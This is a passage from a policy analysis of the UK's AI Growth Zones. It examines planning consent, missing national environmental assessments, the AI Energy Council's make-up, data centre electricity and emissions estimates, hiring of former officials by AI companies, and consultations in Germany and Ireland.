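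Councils also had their own reasons to want a zone, including the extra business rates in England, and their support does not prove that residents agreed. Ian Lavery, the Labour MP for Blyth and Ashington, asked Burnham in September to back a pause on new data centres, and told the Commons that many constituents worried about job losses and the infrastructure AI needs. Onwurah, whose constituency is close to the zone, called it "critically important" that communities help to shape AI. Voters in the North East have elected both supporters and critics of the policy, but none of those elections was mainly about data centres.

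Planning committees give residents a more direct hearing. In a statement to the Guardian, relayed by Bot Mutiny, the government said that local planning considers the community benefits of most proposed data centres. In Lanarkshire, DataVita still had to apply to the council for permission to build another data centre after the zone was designated, according to Scottish Construction Now's *DataVita submits plans for third data centre at Chapelhall*.

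People do use the planning process to object. Shipton (2026) reports in *Council accused of rushing controversial data centre plan* that a data centre planned for Cardiff, which is not among the named sites in the zones, attracted more individual objections than any other proposal in the council's history. Critics accused the council of hurrying the plan to committee. Objectors can at least see which councillors vote for a scheme and what reasons they give, which they could not do when ministers chose the zones.

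Local committees may decide a shrinking share of data centre development. In its November 2025 paper, DSIT expected most AI data centres to go through the ordinary local process, with only a few very large ones going to ministers. But Alexander's (2026) mapping of the sector, *Inside the reality of Britain’s data centre boom*, found that most new capacity will bypass local planning. Both could be right, because one very large data centre can use as much electricity as dozens of ordinary ones, so councils could still decide most applications even if ministers approve most of the capacity.

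Councils often rule on planning applications for zones they have already supported, because the government required a letter of support from the relevant councils before it would choose a zone. Under planning law, councillors should judge each application on its merits and with an open mind, whatever their council has said in public. An objector in Chapelhall might still doubt that councillors would do so, because the council had welcomed the investment.

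## Were the environmental effects assessed before the policy was set?

The UK government appears to have designated all five AI Growth Zones without publishing a national assessment of their environmental effects. Spotlight on Corruption writes in its summary of *Zoned Out* that the government has "yet to release" national environmental and social impact assessments, so officials may have written some and kept them private. That is plausible because the Environment Act 2021 requires ministers to consider environmental principles when they make policy, but not to publish their reasoning.

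Spotlight also recommends that the government "immediately publish" an assessment of the whole strategy and one for each zone. If these assessments don't exist, officials would first have to carry them out, and some companies are already building in the zones.

### National assessments

DSIT's policy paper of November 2025 set out what the zones would receive, so it would have been a natural place for an environmental assessment. Ministers summarised the package on 1 December 2025 for the AI Energy Council, the government's forum on power for AI. The minutes of that meeting contain no mention of an environmental assessment of the zones.

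An environmental assessment is more likely to exist for the draft National Policy Statement of October 2026, because the Planning Act requires ministers to appraise its sustainability. The UK government published a sustainability appraisal with its energy policy statements, and a separate assessment of the effects on protected habitats. In its notice of the data centre consultation, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade reports an equality analysis but no sustainability appraisal, though it may have published one with the draft itself.

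An appraisal would do little to weaken Spotlight's claim, because the draft came out nine months after the last designation and does not cover the zones.

The government has included data centres in its climate modelling but has not modelled them separately. In October 2025 environmental and technology groups wrote to Ed Miliband, then energy secretary, about the government's plan for meeting its carbon budgets, the legal limits on UK emissions over five-year periods. They asked whether the plan would count emissions from data centres (Foxglove, *Data centres and the Carbon Budget Delivery Plan*, 2025).

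Miliband answered four months later, after the chair of the Environmental Audit Committee had asked much the same question. His reply, the Environmental Audit Committee's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2026), is dated 20 February. According to the news story *Miliband says climate impact of data centres is uncertain*, he wrote that the modelling covers data centres through its projection of overall growth in electricity demand, which follows broader economic trends. He called future demand from data centres "inherently uncertain" and promised to test a range of possibilities.

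Projecting from broad economic trends is reasonable for an ordinary industry, but it could easily miss a sudden build-out by a single industry, especially one that ministers are trying to speed up. The government had also designated all five zones by the time Miliband promised the tests.

In February 2025, while DSIT was inviting expressions of interest in the zones, the National Engineering Policy Centre urged the government to set environmental requirements for data centres and make technology firms report their electricity and water use accurately, according to Global Government Forum's *Data centres threaten UK’s ability to meet climate targets, fear MPs*.

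The UK government's *Water use in data centre and AI appendix 2* recommends making water infrastructure "a core consideration" in planning the zones, requiring a water risk assessment for each site, and restricting new data centres in areas that are seriously short of water. DSIT's selection criteria partly met these recommendations by requiring applicants to have written confirmation from the local water supplier. But the first zone, Culham, is in the Thames Water region, which the Environment Agency classes as seriously water-stressed.

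### The AI Energy Council

The government announced the AI Energy Council in January 2025, in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan. DSIT and the energy department set it up, and their secretaries of state co-chaired it.

The AI Energy Council (2025) published its terms of reference in September. Its first objective is to advise on whether the energy system is ready for AI, so that the government can "ensure the maximum growth of the sector". The second is to promote sustainability, including low-carbon power, reuse of waste heat, cooling that uses less water and electricity, and standard ways to measure a data centre's environmental performance. The third concerns the use of AI in the energy system.

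The government's page on the AI Energy Council lists 15 organisations that attend:

| Kind of organisation | Attendees |
|---|---|
| Technology and data centre companies | Amazon Web Services, Arm, Equinix, Google, Microsoft |
| Energy companies and trade associations | EDF Energy, Energy Networks Association, National Grid, Nuclear Industry Association, Scottish Power |
| Public bodies | Ofgem, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the research agency ARIA |
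| Investor | Brookfield |
| Research institute | Centre for Net Zero |

EuropeanPowell reports that DSIT confirmed it had not invited any environmental NGO. The Centre for Net Zero comes closest, but it belongs to the energy supplier Octopus and studies how to cut emissions from energy. One would not expect it to represent people worried about a river or a nature reserve.

The Council's work on electricity supply requires grid operators and companies that want to connect to the grid, but that doesn't justify leaving out environmental groups, which have expertise in several subjects covered by its second objective. The terms of reference also let the Council invite guests. Epoch AI, the International Energy Agency and the Royal Academy of Engineering all attended meetings, so a wildlife or water charity could have attended one without becoming a member. Confidentiality would not have prevented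 this, because the Council discusses only information suitable for public release.

The minutes of four meetings between April 2025 and April 2026 deal mostly with demand forecasts and how to get connected sooner. None cont的ains the word "emissions". Water comes up once, in the AI Energy Council's minutes for 30 June 2025, in a concern about how long a site has to wait for a water connection.

Pollution gets some attention as a side effect of grid problems. According to its minutes for 13 April 2026, the AI Energy Council discussed connections that the network can cut back at busy times. Attendees warned that data centres with such a connection would rely more on diesel generators, which pollute and need permits. They preferred voluntary arrangements, and some suggested batteries and solar panels on site. An environmental group might have agreed about the diesel, but would probably also have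 asked whether the country could power so many data centres cleanly.

### The Sustainability Working Group

The Council also had a Sustainability Working Group, which met only once up to July 2026. Spotlight's summary gives that period as "17 months" from the group's establishment in January 2025, while EuropeanPowell and Smoke both count from April 2025.

April is much more likely to be right, and may even be too early. In a written answer on 23 January 2025, the energy department told MPs that officials were still agreeing the Council's membership and terms of reference (UK Parliament, 2025). The Council first met on 8 April, and the AI Energy Council's minutes of that meeting record a suggestion that sub-groups could work on particular topics and report back. A working group of the Council can hardly have existed before then. Spotlight's summary probably uses the date when the government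 announced the Council.

The group therefore met once in at most 15 months, not 17. This barely weakens Spotlight's criticism, because the full Council met at least four times in the same period.

Smoke reports that the working group's invitees included Google, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Brookfield, Equinix, several energy companies and some universities. The academics could have raised environmental concerns independently of the industry. The full Council could also have dealt with sustainability, but its minutes show little sign of this beyond an early discussion of energy performance measures.

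### How much electricity and water is at stake

Forecasts differ on how far data centres' electricity use will rise from today's 2.5% of the UK total. Clark and colleagues report an expected four-fold increase by 2030, but NESO, which runs the electricity system, told the Council in June 2025 that demand could triple by 2030, to around 7% of the national total. Energy UK cites a forecast of 12% of Great Britain's demand by 2050, but warns that such forecasts vary widely depending on how quickly people adopt AI.

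The zones could account for most of the growth to 2030. A site that draws 500 MW all year uses 4.4 terawatt-hours (TWh), so five would use about 22 TWh. That is about 7% of the roughly 300 TWh the UK uses each year, and nearly three times what all its data centres use now. The zones may not reach that size by 2030 or run at full power, but a national assessment could have started from a calculation like this.

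Higher demand could also have benefits. Energy UK argues that data centres connected to the grid would share its fixed costs, which could lower other customers' bills, and that with policy changes they could help pay for more low-carbon generation. NESO told the Council in April 2026 that the 6 GW of data centres the government expects by 2030 was manageable and broadly in line with plans for clean power, but that going beyond 6 GW would need further work. The Council had already agreed to look at 8 GW and 10 GW.

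Water use is harder to estimate. Clark and colleagues explain that it depends on a data centre's size and cooling method. Evaporating water is a cheap way to remove heat, but it requires a constant supply of water, and the most in hot weather, when rivers are low. A sealed system reuses the same water and needs far less, though it often takes more electricity to run. Power stations also use water, according to the UK government's *Water use in data centre and AI report*, so even a data centre with dry cooling can add to water use elsewhere through the electricity it consumes.

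Poor records make a national estimate even harder. The Environment Agency said in July 2025 that data centres do not have to record how much water they use, according to Global Government Forum. EconoTimes' *Commons Panel Examines Planning Rules for Large UK Data Centers* (2026) reports that a year later the trade association Water UK said national forecasts did not fully account for data centres. A water company can tell a developer that it has enough water for one site, but may not know how much other planned sites nearby will need.

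### The dispute over East Havering

Published figures for individual data centres depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. In August 2026 the Guardian reported that a proposed campus at East Havering, on the edge of London and outside the zones, would emit 1.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. It first compared this to 27,000 flights to New York, then corrected the number to 8,480. O'Malley (2026), in *The Guardian’s data centre reporting is needlessly hysterical*, objects less to the flight comparison than to the claim that the campus would add 1.2 million tonnes every year.

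The estimate came from the developer's own planning documents, so campaigners did not invent it. O'Malley works through the method. The developer started with a typical 50 MW data centre. That figure covers only the computers, so the developer multiplied it by 1.326 to allow for cooling, lighting and other equipment:

- 50 MW × 1.326 = 66.3 MW of total power;
- 66.3 MW × 24 hours × 365 days = about 581,000 megawatt-hours, or 581 gigawatt-hours (GWh), a year.

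The whole campus would be 600 MW, twelve times as large, so it would use about 7 TWh a year, nearly as much as all the UK's existing data centres. At the developer's assumed 0.14 kg of emissions per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cause about 980,000 tonnes of emissions a year. The rest of the 1.2 million tonnes presumably comes from other sources, such as construction or backup generators.

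The calculation assumes that the computers run at full power all the time. O'Malley considers this assumption fair for East Havering because demand for AI seems almost unlimited, but reports that the government has disputed it for other data centres.

Existing UK data centres run at much less than full power. Their 2 GW of capacity would use 17.5 TWh a year if it ran constantly, but they use about 7.5 TWh (2.5% of the country's electricity), or 43% of that maximum. Some of the capacity is probably empty space or a reserve in case equipment fails. New AI data centres are likely to run closer to full power, because their chips are too expensive to leave idle. DSIT's estimate of the electricity discount for a 500 MW site implies average use of 76% of capacity.

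The other important assumption is the emissions rate of 0.14 kg. It may be fair for one year, but if the grid becomes cleaner, the same data centre will cause lower emissions each year. The table shows how much the two assumptions change the result for electricity at East Havering.

| Average use of capacity | Electricity per year | Emissions at 0.14 kg per kWh | Emissions if the rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
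| 100% | 7.0 TWh | 980,000 tonnes | 490,000 tonnes |
| 76% | 5.3 TWh | 740,000 tonnes | 370,000 tonnes |
| 43% | 3.0 TWh | 420,000 tonnes | 210,000 tonnes |

The highest figure is more than four times the lowest, but even the lowest is a lot of pollution for one development. The 0.14 kg figure could also be too low, because it is an average for the grid, and gas power stations meet most of the extra demand on a still winter evening. Matikainen and Chanda conclude that some rise in emissions from data centres is largely unavoidable in the short term, because data centres need constant power and wind and solar farms can't supply it.

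A data centre that burns its own gas gets no benefit from a cleaner grid. Gas generation typically emits 0.4 kg or more per kilowatt-hour, about three times the rate in the East Havering estimate. The trade association Future Energy Networks has received more than 100 requests for gas connections since 2024 (Takver, 2026, *UK Data Centre Power Supplier Accused of Giving 'Lifeline' to Fossil Fuel Industry*). Some of those projects will not go ahead, and others may want gas only for backup. But under the government's October 2026 policy, "exceptionally strategic" data centres can run on gas turbines while they wait for a grid connection.

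Large operators also buy renewable electricity through long-term contracts and have set voluntary targets for 2030. Clark and colleagues note that some studies question whether these contracts reduce emissions. A company that buys power from an existing wind farm may leave other customers with more of the gas-fired power.

Campaigners' figures need the same scrutiny. In *Foxglove comment on UK Green Party’s call* (Hegarty, 2026), Rosa Curling of Foxglove warned that a single new data centre could demand a gigawatt and that "millions of tonnes of climate pollution" would follow. At 0.14 kg per kilowatt-hour, using a gigawatt all year causes about 1.2 million tonnes of emissions. "Millions" is correct for several such data centres, for one over several years, or for one that runs on gas.

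### What project assessments can catch

The government's main reply is that the planning system examines each data centre's environmental effects. The planning system is best suited to effects that depend on the site. *AI data centres in the UK*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, lists air quality, standby generators, water use and cooling among the issues developers face when seeking consent. A planning authority can ask for a quieter cooling system or fewer diesel generators, and the Environment Agency can refuse a permit. *NSIPs*, a policy paper from the environment department, Defra, explains how data centres approved by ministers must calculate and deliver an overall gain for wildlife habitats.

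Project assessments also produce information that nobody has published nationally. O'Malley could check the East Havering estimate only because the developer had to include its calculations in a planning application.

But in England, a data centre generally needs a full environmental impact assessment only if the authority decides that the centre is likely to have significant effects, and the authority can get this wrong. The Iver permission may be an example. The government gave it up after two campaign groups went to court, arguing that the government had not properly considered the data centre's electricity demand.

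Scotland tightened its rules in September 2026 and now requires an environmental impact assessment for data centres above 50 MW, according to BusinessGreen's *'No-brainer': Scotland mandates environmental impact assessments for large data centre projects* (2026). This should cover the largest new buildings in the Lanarkshire zone, but the rule came almost eight months after the UK government designated the zone.

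Even a thorough assessment of one project cannot compare places that the developer never considered. A planning inspector at Culham can consider whether the local water supply is adequate, but not whether the government should have put the zone in a wetter area. An inspector also cannot decide how much of the country's remaining carbon budget should go to data centres. The UK's limit for 2033 to 2037 averages 193 million tonnes a year, and East Havering's 1.2 million tonnes would be about 0.6% of that. Ten such campuses would use about 6%, and other industries or households would have to cut their emissions further to keep the UK within its limit.

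Parliament has started to look at these national effects. The Environmental Audit Committee's inquiry covers data centres' energy and water use and what they mean for the UK's climate targets, according to techUK's *Environmental Audit Committee*. The committee set a deadline of 6 April 2026 for written evidence, more than two months after the government named the fifth zone.

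## What does the hiring of former officials by AI companies show?

AI companies hired 38 former ministers and senior civil servants in roughly the two years after July 2024, according to Spotlight on Corruption. Two of them had worked on the AI Growth Zones policy. Matt Clifford, who proposed the zones, joined the AI company Anthropic, and Imran Shafi, a DSIT director, joined the data centre company Nscale. The government has rules to stop officials from favouring a future employer. Nothing published about either case shows that the prospect of a job affected the policy.

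### Who is in the count

Spotlight's summary gives the same period for the hires as for the meetings, July 2024 to June 2026. According to EuropeanPowell, the count of 38 runs to September 2026 and includes nine people from DSIT. The later date is probably right, because the count also includes Clifford, who announced the Anthropic job only on 2 September.

EuropeanPowell also describes the 38 as appointments, and one person can hold several. City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll* reports that Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, advises both Microsoft and Anthropic, so he could account for two of the 38.

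Spotlight's summary does not define an AI company, and DSIT's lists of leavers show that the count depends heavily on the definition. Of the six people in DSIT's list for 2025, three joined companies that clearly qualify. Shafi went to Nscale, and Daisy McGregor and James Lowe went to Anthropic. The four in DSIT's list for early 2026 are harder to classify. One joined the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank and consultancy, as an AI engineer. Two joined IT companies, and the fourth went to the body that runs English and Welsh cricket. Another official, Laura Gilbert, left DSIT at the end of 2024 to become head of AI for government at the Ellison Institute, a research organisation. Spotlight's count of nine probably includes some people who joined borderline employers, or people who are not in these lists, such as former ministers and directors general.

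Counts of former officials hired by AI companies depend heavily on who is included. Young, Tucker and Cadwalladr (2026), writing for the news site the Nerve, found that the software company Palantir alone had recruited 32 people from the UK government and public sector. These recruits included intelligence chiefs, members of the House of Lords and NHS staff, many of whom Spotlight would not have counted as ministers or senior civil servants.

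Spotlight's summary also doesn't say how many ministers and senior officials left government in the period, or how many joined other industries. The 38 moves to AI companies would be unremarkable out of 2,000 departures, but out of 200 they would mean that almost one in five leavers went to a single industry.

Some of the 38 former officials probably left government before the zones existed. Labour won power in July 2024, which put many Conservative ministers and their advisers out of work. Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's chief of staff, later took an external affairs job at Anthropic, according to *Business appointment application* (2025), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which vetted such moves at the time. Booth-Smith could not have shaped a Labour policy from inside government to please a future employer, but could help Anthropic influence ministers now.

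Simon Case, by contrast, was still cabinet secretary, the most senior civil servant, while Clifford was writing the Action Plan. He left that post in December 2024 and, according to ACOBA, became an adviser in October 2025 to Invisible Technologies, which helps companies train AI models.

### The business appointment rules

The *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* are meant to prevent reasonable concern that the hope of a job might influence an official's decisions. They are also meant to stop former officials from exploiting their contacts or confidential information, and companies from gaining an improper advantage by hiring them. Ministers have their own version of the rules.

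| Former post | Jobs that require an application | Who decides or advises |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | Any, for two years | The Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards advises |
| Permanent secretary or director general | Any, for two years | The prime minister decides, on the Civil Service Commission's advice |
| Director or deputy director | Those linked to their government work, or that involve lobbying, for two years | The department |
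| More junior official | The same, normally for one year | The department |
| Special adviser | Any outside their party, for one or two years | The department's permanent secretary, with the Commission's advice on the most senior |

A director or deputy director must apply if, for example, they helped develop policy that affects the company, had official dealings with it in their last two years, or saw its competitors' commercial secrets. Departments handle the vast majority of civil servants' applications themselves, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Advising on exits* (2025).

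The decision-maker can impose a waiting period of up to two years, and permanent secretaries normally wait at least three months. People at the top two ranks also generally face a two-year ban on lobbying the government. Other conditions can bar someone from working on particular subjects or government contracts. The Commission can also advise that a job is unsuitable, but the prime minister has the final say.

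The ban on lobbying does not cover all contact with government. Under separate guidance, the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, a former official who asks for a meeting on the company's behalf is lobbying, but one who accepts the government's invitation to a round table may not be. The transparency returns do not record who asked for a meeting, so they cannot show whether anyone has broken a ban.

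ACOBA advised on the most senior cases until 13 October 2025, when the government closed it and divided its work between the Commission and the Independent Adviser, according to *ACOBA’s closure* (2025). Eric Pickles, a former chair, had told MPs that ACOBA was "next to useless", Markson (2025) reported in Civil Service World's *Revolving-doors shakeup*. The Commission also took on auditing how departments decide the more junior cases, and it began its first audit in April 2026, according to Markson (2026) in *Civil Service Commission launches review of revolving-doors rules*.

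Breaking the rules has limited consequences. The Cabinet Office minister Nick Thomas-Symonds (2025) told Parliament that the prime minister may ask a former minister who commits a serious breach to repay severance pay. The guidance sets out no fine for civil servants. The Commission publishes breaches on its website and in its annual report, so the main penalty is embarrassment. Isabel Doverty, ACOBA's last chair, warned that the reforms needed to go further and departments had to show more commitment (Markson, 2025, *The end of Acoba*).

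### Imran Shafi and Nscale

Shafi's move is more closely related to the zones than the other one. Shafi was DSIT's director for AI opportunities and AI policy, one of the department's most senior AI posts, and left on 1 June 2025 to become Nscale's chief strategy officer. Nscale builds and runs AI data centres, so it could benefit directly from a policy of connecting them to the grid sooner.

DSIT, rather than ACOBA, decided on the application because a director ranks below the level that ACOBA then covered. It approved the move without a waiting period, so the move was within the rules and is not in itself evidence of wrongdoing by Shafi or Nscale. The conditions required Shafi to withdraw from live policy discussions immediately and, while still a civil servant, to keep out of commercial discussions that might involve Nscale. They also barred Shafi from using privileged information and,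 for one year, from lobbying the government for Nscale or using contacts there to influence policy.

DSIT still allowed contact with the government about Nscale's work on "matters aligned with government policy". Because the government wanted companies to build AI data centres quickly, this exception could cover much of what Nscale does.

Other people who left DSIT got quite different terms:

| Former DSIT post | New employer | Ban on lobbying | Ban on engaging with the government |
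|---|---|---|---|
| Director, AI opportunities and AI policy (Shafi) | Nscale | One year | None |
| Deputy director, AI international policy (McGregor) | Anthropic | One year | Three months |
| Head of AI engineering (Lowe) | Anthropic | None | None |
| Deputy director, strategic engagement | One Small Thing, a charity | Two years | None |
| Deputy director, digital identity | Mastek, an IT company | Two years | None |

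Lowe took a technical job, which may explain the lack of a lobbying ban. It is harder to see why a deputy director who became head of communications at a charity got a ban twice as long as Shafi's. DSIT did not publish its reasons. They may be good, but the Commission's audits are supposed to find this sort of inconsistency.

 

Nscale met ministers in December 2024 and January 2025, but the published records do not show whether Shafi attended or when job discussions began. If they began in May 2025, the government had already adopted the Action Plan and opened applications for the zones. If they began in December 2024, that would be much more troubling, because Shafi could have been advising on a plan that a prospective employer stood to gain from.

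After hiring Shafi, Nscale was not among the companies known to have met ministers about AI infrastructure in the six weeks before the November 2025 policy paper. This is slight evidence against the idea that the hire helped the company get time with ministers, although it may have had contact that the returns leave out. The one-year ban on lobbying ended in June 2026.

### Matt Clifford and Anthropic

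Clifford's move to Anthropic attracted more attention but is less closely connected to the zones. Anthropic develops AI models and would benefit from more computing capacity in Britain, but it is not one of the zones' named developers. Clifford stepped down as the prime minister's adviser in 2025 and joined Anthropic about 20 months after the government published the Action Plan.

EuropeanPowell describes Clifford's new job as that of a government lobbyist. According to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*, Clifford is managing director for international affairs, a role that covers governments outside North America. Anthropic told The Stack that its policy team, which Clifford was joining, would make sure the company "maintains productive relationships with governments in every region". Clifford wrote that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's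 impact, and that Anthropic took seriously people's wish to have a say.

The dispute that followed was about a different public post, Clifford's position as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research. He at first planned to stay on as chair. Chi Onwurah called this a "clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter to the AI minister. The Business and Trade Committee also asked how the department had assessed the conflict.

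Anthropic replied that Clifford would stay out of any matter that conflicted with his role at ARIA, and that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided on procurement and spending within programmes. The company said both ARIA and the business department had agreed to the arrangement, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*.

Clifford nevertheless decided on 6 September to resign so that the new job would not become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work", according to *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026). He agreed to stay until 6 November at the government's request.

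In a letter to Onwurah, the science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), said officials learned of the Anthropic job on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August. For the last two months, he said, they also barred ARIA from agreeing any partnership with Anthropic and required it to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards.

This reveals a probable gap in the rules, though it has no bearing on what Clifford recommended in 2024. According to EuropeanPowell, *Zoned Out* lists business appointment advice on the Anthropic job as "not available", which could suggest that Clifford failed to ask for it. But the rules cover civil servants and special advisers, and do not mention unpaid advisers whom ministers appoint directly. McDonald's letter refers instead to the code of conduct for board members of public bodies. Clifford may therefore have had no duty to seek advice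 about the earlier role. The government first published guidance on direct appointments on 30 October 2025, as Thomas-Symonds (2025) told Parliament in *Ministers*, more than nine months after the Action Plan came out.

Clifford's investments raise a more serious question about the plan, because Clifford held them while advising the government. Democracy for Sale obtained documents showing that Clifford had interests in almost 500 technology firms. Many were in health technology and life sciences, according to EuropeanPowell, and would have gained little from data centre policy. But DSIT withheld hundreds of the declared interests, so outsiders cannot check whether any of the firms stood to benefit from the zones.

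The government maintained that it had dealt with this. The AI minister Feryal Clark told Parliament in *Matt Clifford* (2025) that Clifford had declared outside interests and agreed safeguards with DSIT's permanent secretary, and that these were "published on gov.uk". EuropeanPowell writes that the government has published no plan for managing the conflicts. Both could be partly right if the government published a short statement of the safeguards but not the interests they were meant to address.

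### Did the prospect of a job affect the policy?

An official can be influenced by the industry without a job offer or any improper agreement. Someone who hopes to work for a data centre company in a few years may avoid annoying such companies now. The magazine Prospect's *Where do politicians go when it is time to leave the stage* describes this risk as making critical decisions "with an eye to future job opportunities". The rules are poorly suited to preventing it, because DSIT could tell Shafi to withdraw from policy work only once it knew about the job, and could do nothing about advice already given.

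The same moves also have an innocent explanation, which is that government needs people who understand AI, and many of the other jobs for such people are at AI companies. A department that barred its engineers from the industry for two years would struggle to recruit them. Pat McFadden, then the minister responsible for the rules, complained that slow decisions already put people off government jobs. The rules also describe movement between government and other sectors as being in the public interest.

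Former advisers were going into lobbying long before the AI boom. The Conversation's *Most special advisers become lobbyists after leaving government* reports on the careers of 521 people who advised ministers between 1997 and 2017. The hires by AI companies look less unusual in that light. They may be just as worrying, though, because according to the article the government rarely enforces the two-year wait before lobbying.

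Several kinds of evidence could help to separate the two explanations:

- the dates of job discussions, set against the decisions the person was working on at the time;
- drafts or emails in which the person pushed for a measure that helped the future employer, especially against colleagues' advice;
- the share of DSIT's AI officials who joined companies affected by their work, compared with officials in energy or telecoms;
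- the company's contact with government before and after the hire.

*Zoned Out* offers little of this. Spotlight's summary includes no comparison group for the count of 38, and the minutes of Nscale's December 2024 meeting are heavily redacted. Spotlight does not claim in the summary that any of the hires changed a decision, and none of its recommendations there concerns the rules on jobs officials take after leaving government.

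The count also leaves out people who move in the other direction. The Tony Blair Institute and the Ellison Institute placed senior staff in DSIT, and the AI company Faculty placed one employee there, according to openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*. In one case, the Tony Blair Institute hired a senior civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then lent them back to DSIT to do their old job. Such placements bring in expertise that government lacks, but they let someone work on current policy while employed by an organisation with an interest in it.

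## Do other countries consult more widely on data centres?

Spotlight on Corruption says in its summary that Germany, Canada and Ireland held "significant public consultations on their national data centre strategies", and that these led to "more robust environmental requirements". All three countries did consult the public, but only Germany's consultation was about a national data centre strategy. Only Ireland adopted clearly stricter environmental rules afterwards, and it was already restricting data centres because the grid around Dublin was nearly full.

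### Germany

Germany's digital ministry opened a consultation on a national data centre strategy on 21 August 2025, according to *Positionen der GDA für eine nationale Rechenzentrumsstrategie*, the response from the German Datacenter Association, a trade body with about 260 member companies. The ministry asked a list of questions before there was an official draft. *Beitrag Berlins im Rahmen des Konsultationsprozesses zur Erarbeitung der Nationalen Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (Daniel Pemp and colleagues, 2025), the Berlin state government's response, is dated 25 September, so the consultation probably lasted about five weeks.

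The ministry put responses on its website. It is unclear how many there were in total, but they came from more than just companies. The Gesellschaft für Informatik (2025), a professional society for computer scientists, answered the ministry's questions, as did at least one individual. Schmidt (2025), in *Strategiefragen RZ-Standort-Deutschland 2030*, argued that data centres differ too much for a single strategy and suggested sorting them into about five size classes first. The industry federation BDI wanted much faster permits and fewer regulatory hurdles.

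When an unofficial draft of the strategy appeared in January 2026, the head of the internet industry association eco was pleased that the ministry had "taken up key points of criticism and demands from the industry" (*Alexander Rabe on the Draft of the National Data Centre Strategy*, 2026). The proposals he praised included a revision of the rules on grid connections, which the government kept in the final text.

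The German government published its data centre strategy on 18 March 2026, with 28 measures planned for the following 12 months, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *National strategy, investment incentives, and planning*. The strategy, the Bundesregierung's *Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (2026), is mainly a plan for growth. The government wants to at least double Germany's 2,980 MW of data centre capacity by 2030 and quadruple the part used for AI and other high-performance computing. It also wants cheaper electricity for data centres and faster planning decisions.

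Germany's strict environmental rules for data centres come from an older law, the Energy Efficiency Act. Since 1 January 2024, operators have had to cover 50% of their electricity use with renewable power. That rule took effect nearly 20 months before the consultation opened, so the consultation cannot have caused it. The share rises to 100% on 1 January 2027. Operators meet the rule on paper, by buying enough renewable electricity to match their use, so a data centre can still draw power from a gas plant on a windless evening.

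The strategy would loosen some of the Act's other requirements. One concerns power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity use divided by what its computers use. A PUE of 1.43, the German average, means that cooling and other equipment add 43% to the computers' consumption. Many operators rent space to other firms and cannot control how much of the contracted power those firms use. A half-used hall still needs much of its cooling, which raises its PUE. The German government therefore wants "more pragmatic" PUE requirements. It also wants the rules on reusing waste heat to allow for sites with no suitable heat network nearby. It planned to propose amendments to the Act in 2026.

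The best evidence for Spotlight's claim is Germany's promise to support EU-wide minimum efficiency standards for data centres and a rating scheme that also takes account of water. But the European Commission was already planning a package on data centre efficiency for 2026, and Germany has only promised to argue for these measures. The consultation may well have influenced the strategy, but its influence is clearest in the parts that industry wanted.

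### Ireland

Ireland's restrictions on data centres began with a shortage of grid capacity. By 2021 the national grid operator, EirGrid, was warning that demand in Dublin was close to the system's limit, according to AlgorithmWatch's *What Ireland’s Data Center Crisis Means for the EU’s AI Sovereignty Plans*. The energy regulator, the CRU, reported in its *Review of Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2025) that data centres used 5% of the country's electricity in 2015 and 21% in 2023, and accounted for 85% of the growth in demand.

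In 2021 Ireland's Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU) told grid operators to judge each new data centre against a set of criteria. It rejected a formal moratorium as contrary to government policy, but the criteria were so demanding that they amounted to one in practice, according to Mondaq's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*.

The CRU consulted twice on what should replace these restrictions, first on a paper published in 2024 and then on a proposed decision published in February 2025, with replies due by 4 April. The consultations covered how new data centres could connect to the electricity grid, which is much narrower than a national strategy. The regulator acknowledged this in its final decision and called for the state to lead on where data centres should go and how to plan infrastructure for them.

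AmCham (2025), which represents American companies in Ireland, replied to both rounds of the consultation. Two local groups that oppose fossil fuel projects, Safety Before LNG and Futureproof Clare, replied jointly to the second round in *Review of Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2025). The total number of replies is unclear.

The CRU published its final policy on 12 December 2025. The law firm Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025) sets out the requirements. They depend on the size of the grid connection, measured in MVA, a unit close to a megawatt.

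| Grid connection | Generation or storage | Renewable electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MVA or more | On site or nearby, enough to match the connection, and selling into the electricity market | 80% of annual demand |
| 1 to 10 MVA | The data centre's own generator, enough to match the connection | 80% of annual demand |
| Under 1 MVA | None | None |

The renewable electricity must come from new or fully rebuilt projects in the Republic of Ireland, and a data centre has six years from when it is switched on to reach 80%. A data centre drawing 100 MW all year would use 876 GWh, so it would have to support about 700 GWh of new renewable generation. That would take around 270 MW of onshore wind turbines, assuming they averaged 30% of their maximum output. German operators, by contrast, do not have to add new wind or solar farms to meet their quota.

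The Irish policy changed after the second round. The law firm Matheson's *Proposed Decision on Data Centre Connections* (2025) reports that the CRU had asked whether to set a minimum size and whether to let grid operators require data centres to reduce their demand at times. The final policy has a minimum size, but the CRU dropped mandatory demand reductions because it thought the generation requirement made them unnecessary. Matheson's summary of the draft does not mention a renewable quota, so the CRU apparently added the 80% rule after hearing from respondents.

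Ireland is the only one of the three countries where a consultation may have led to a stricter environmental rule. Campaign groups had a chance to ask for one, and the rule seems to have appeared afterwards. But the CRU had named Ireland's renewable energy targets as a concern when it opened the second round, so it might have adopted a quota anyway. The duty to provide generation is easier to explain, since it was in the draft and deals directly with the electricity shortage.

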